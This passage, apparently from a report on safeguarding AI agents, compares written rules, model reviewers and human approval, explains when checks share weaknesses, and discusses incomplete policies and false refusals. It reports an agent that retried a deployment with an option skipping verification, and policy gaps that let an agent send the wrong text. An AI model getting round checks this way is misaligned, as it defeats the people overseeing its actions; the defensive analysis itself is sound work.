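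Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the rules group who had to decide whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. It wasn't part of the task, but many travellers would be happy to have it done.

Rules about categories also need a program that assigns each tool to the right category. Yan built this program with a language model. When a simulated user banned a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. The study with people used fixed assignments, so this error didn't affect its results.

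### When two checks are really independent

| Check | What it tends to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Cases that nobody foresaw | A disk holds the only copy of some data, but no server is using it |
| Model review | Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the agent | Both take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite history |
| Human approval | Details that the person doesn't notice | The card names `staging-2`, and the developer clicks "allow" |

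Checks with different weaknesses can work much better together than any one does alone. If two checks each miss one bad request in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same misleading summary, such as an agent's description of an email that leaves out a blind-copied recipient, one in ten still gets past both, and adding a third check that reads the same summary wouldn't help.

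A team can look for weaknesses that checks share by asking where each check gets its information and who can change the check. For example, if a rule and an approval card both rely on the same label to identify a production disk, a wrong label will make both of them wrong. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes as the agent, even if it reads none of the agent's text. A check is also not independent if the agent can edit the check's settings.

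Delegation can remove a policy check's independence without anybody noticing. In Claude Code, the main agent can give part of a task to a second agent. The second agent's reviewer would treat the main agent's instruction as the user's message, so everything in it would look authorised. Anthropic therefore also reviews the instruction at delegation, while it's still clear that an agent wrote it.

Two checks can miss the same dangerous commands even when they seem very different. In the study with 1,053 testers, people blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer also blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. A team that multiplies the two error rates will therefore tend to underestimate its combined risk. It's better to send harmless test requests through both checks and count how many get past both.

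### Incomplete policies and false refusals

Refusing anything the policy doesn't mention protects against some gaps in the policy. Agenra requires a matching permission for each action, and CXI refuses a call that contains an unclassified field. But if the policy allows an action and omits a necessary condition, refusing by default can't supply that condition.

The first version of the report policy in Agenra's own example required the email's text to be public, but not that it came from `Sanitize`. Shivakumar and colleagues later replayed calls from their agent tests and found five that this policy would have admitted with the wrong text. They added the missing rule, which refuses all five. The new version still lets an agent run `Sanitize` on a stranger's document instead of the report and send the result. Preventing that requires another rule about what goes into `Sanitize`.

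CXI's policies had similar problems. An audit of 24 kinds of action found 18 faults, half of them serious, including free-text fields that allowed too much and approvals in ordinary language that nothing verified. Specialists made these mistakes in policies for their own experiments, so a busy company should expect to make them too. After each incident or near miss, the company can ask which rule would have stopped it.

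A policy can also refuse harmless actions. Claude Code's reviewer wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless calls, or about one in 250. That is tolerable if the agent can find another way to do the task, but the other way may be riskier. Anthropic describes an agent that retried a deployment with an option that skips verification after the first attempt failed a preliminary check. A refusal should state the reason and name a permitted next step, such as asking the owner of the rule.

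People who are interrupted too often also look for ways to avoid the interruptions. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic found that many of these rules permitted practically anything. A strict policy that leads people to write such broad rules may leave them less safe than a moderate one.

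A rule's strictness should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. Wrongly holding a routine email for ten minutes is annoying, but wrongly allowing a permanent deletion could be disastrous, so a deletion rule can reasonably refuse more borderline cases. Before enforcing a new rule, a team can check how many ordinary actions it would refuse. Fatmi's system has a mode for this, which records each decision without acting on it. Two weeks of normal work will usually reveal the most common false refusals, though the rule offers no protection until the team enforces it.
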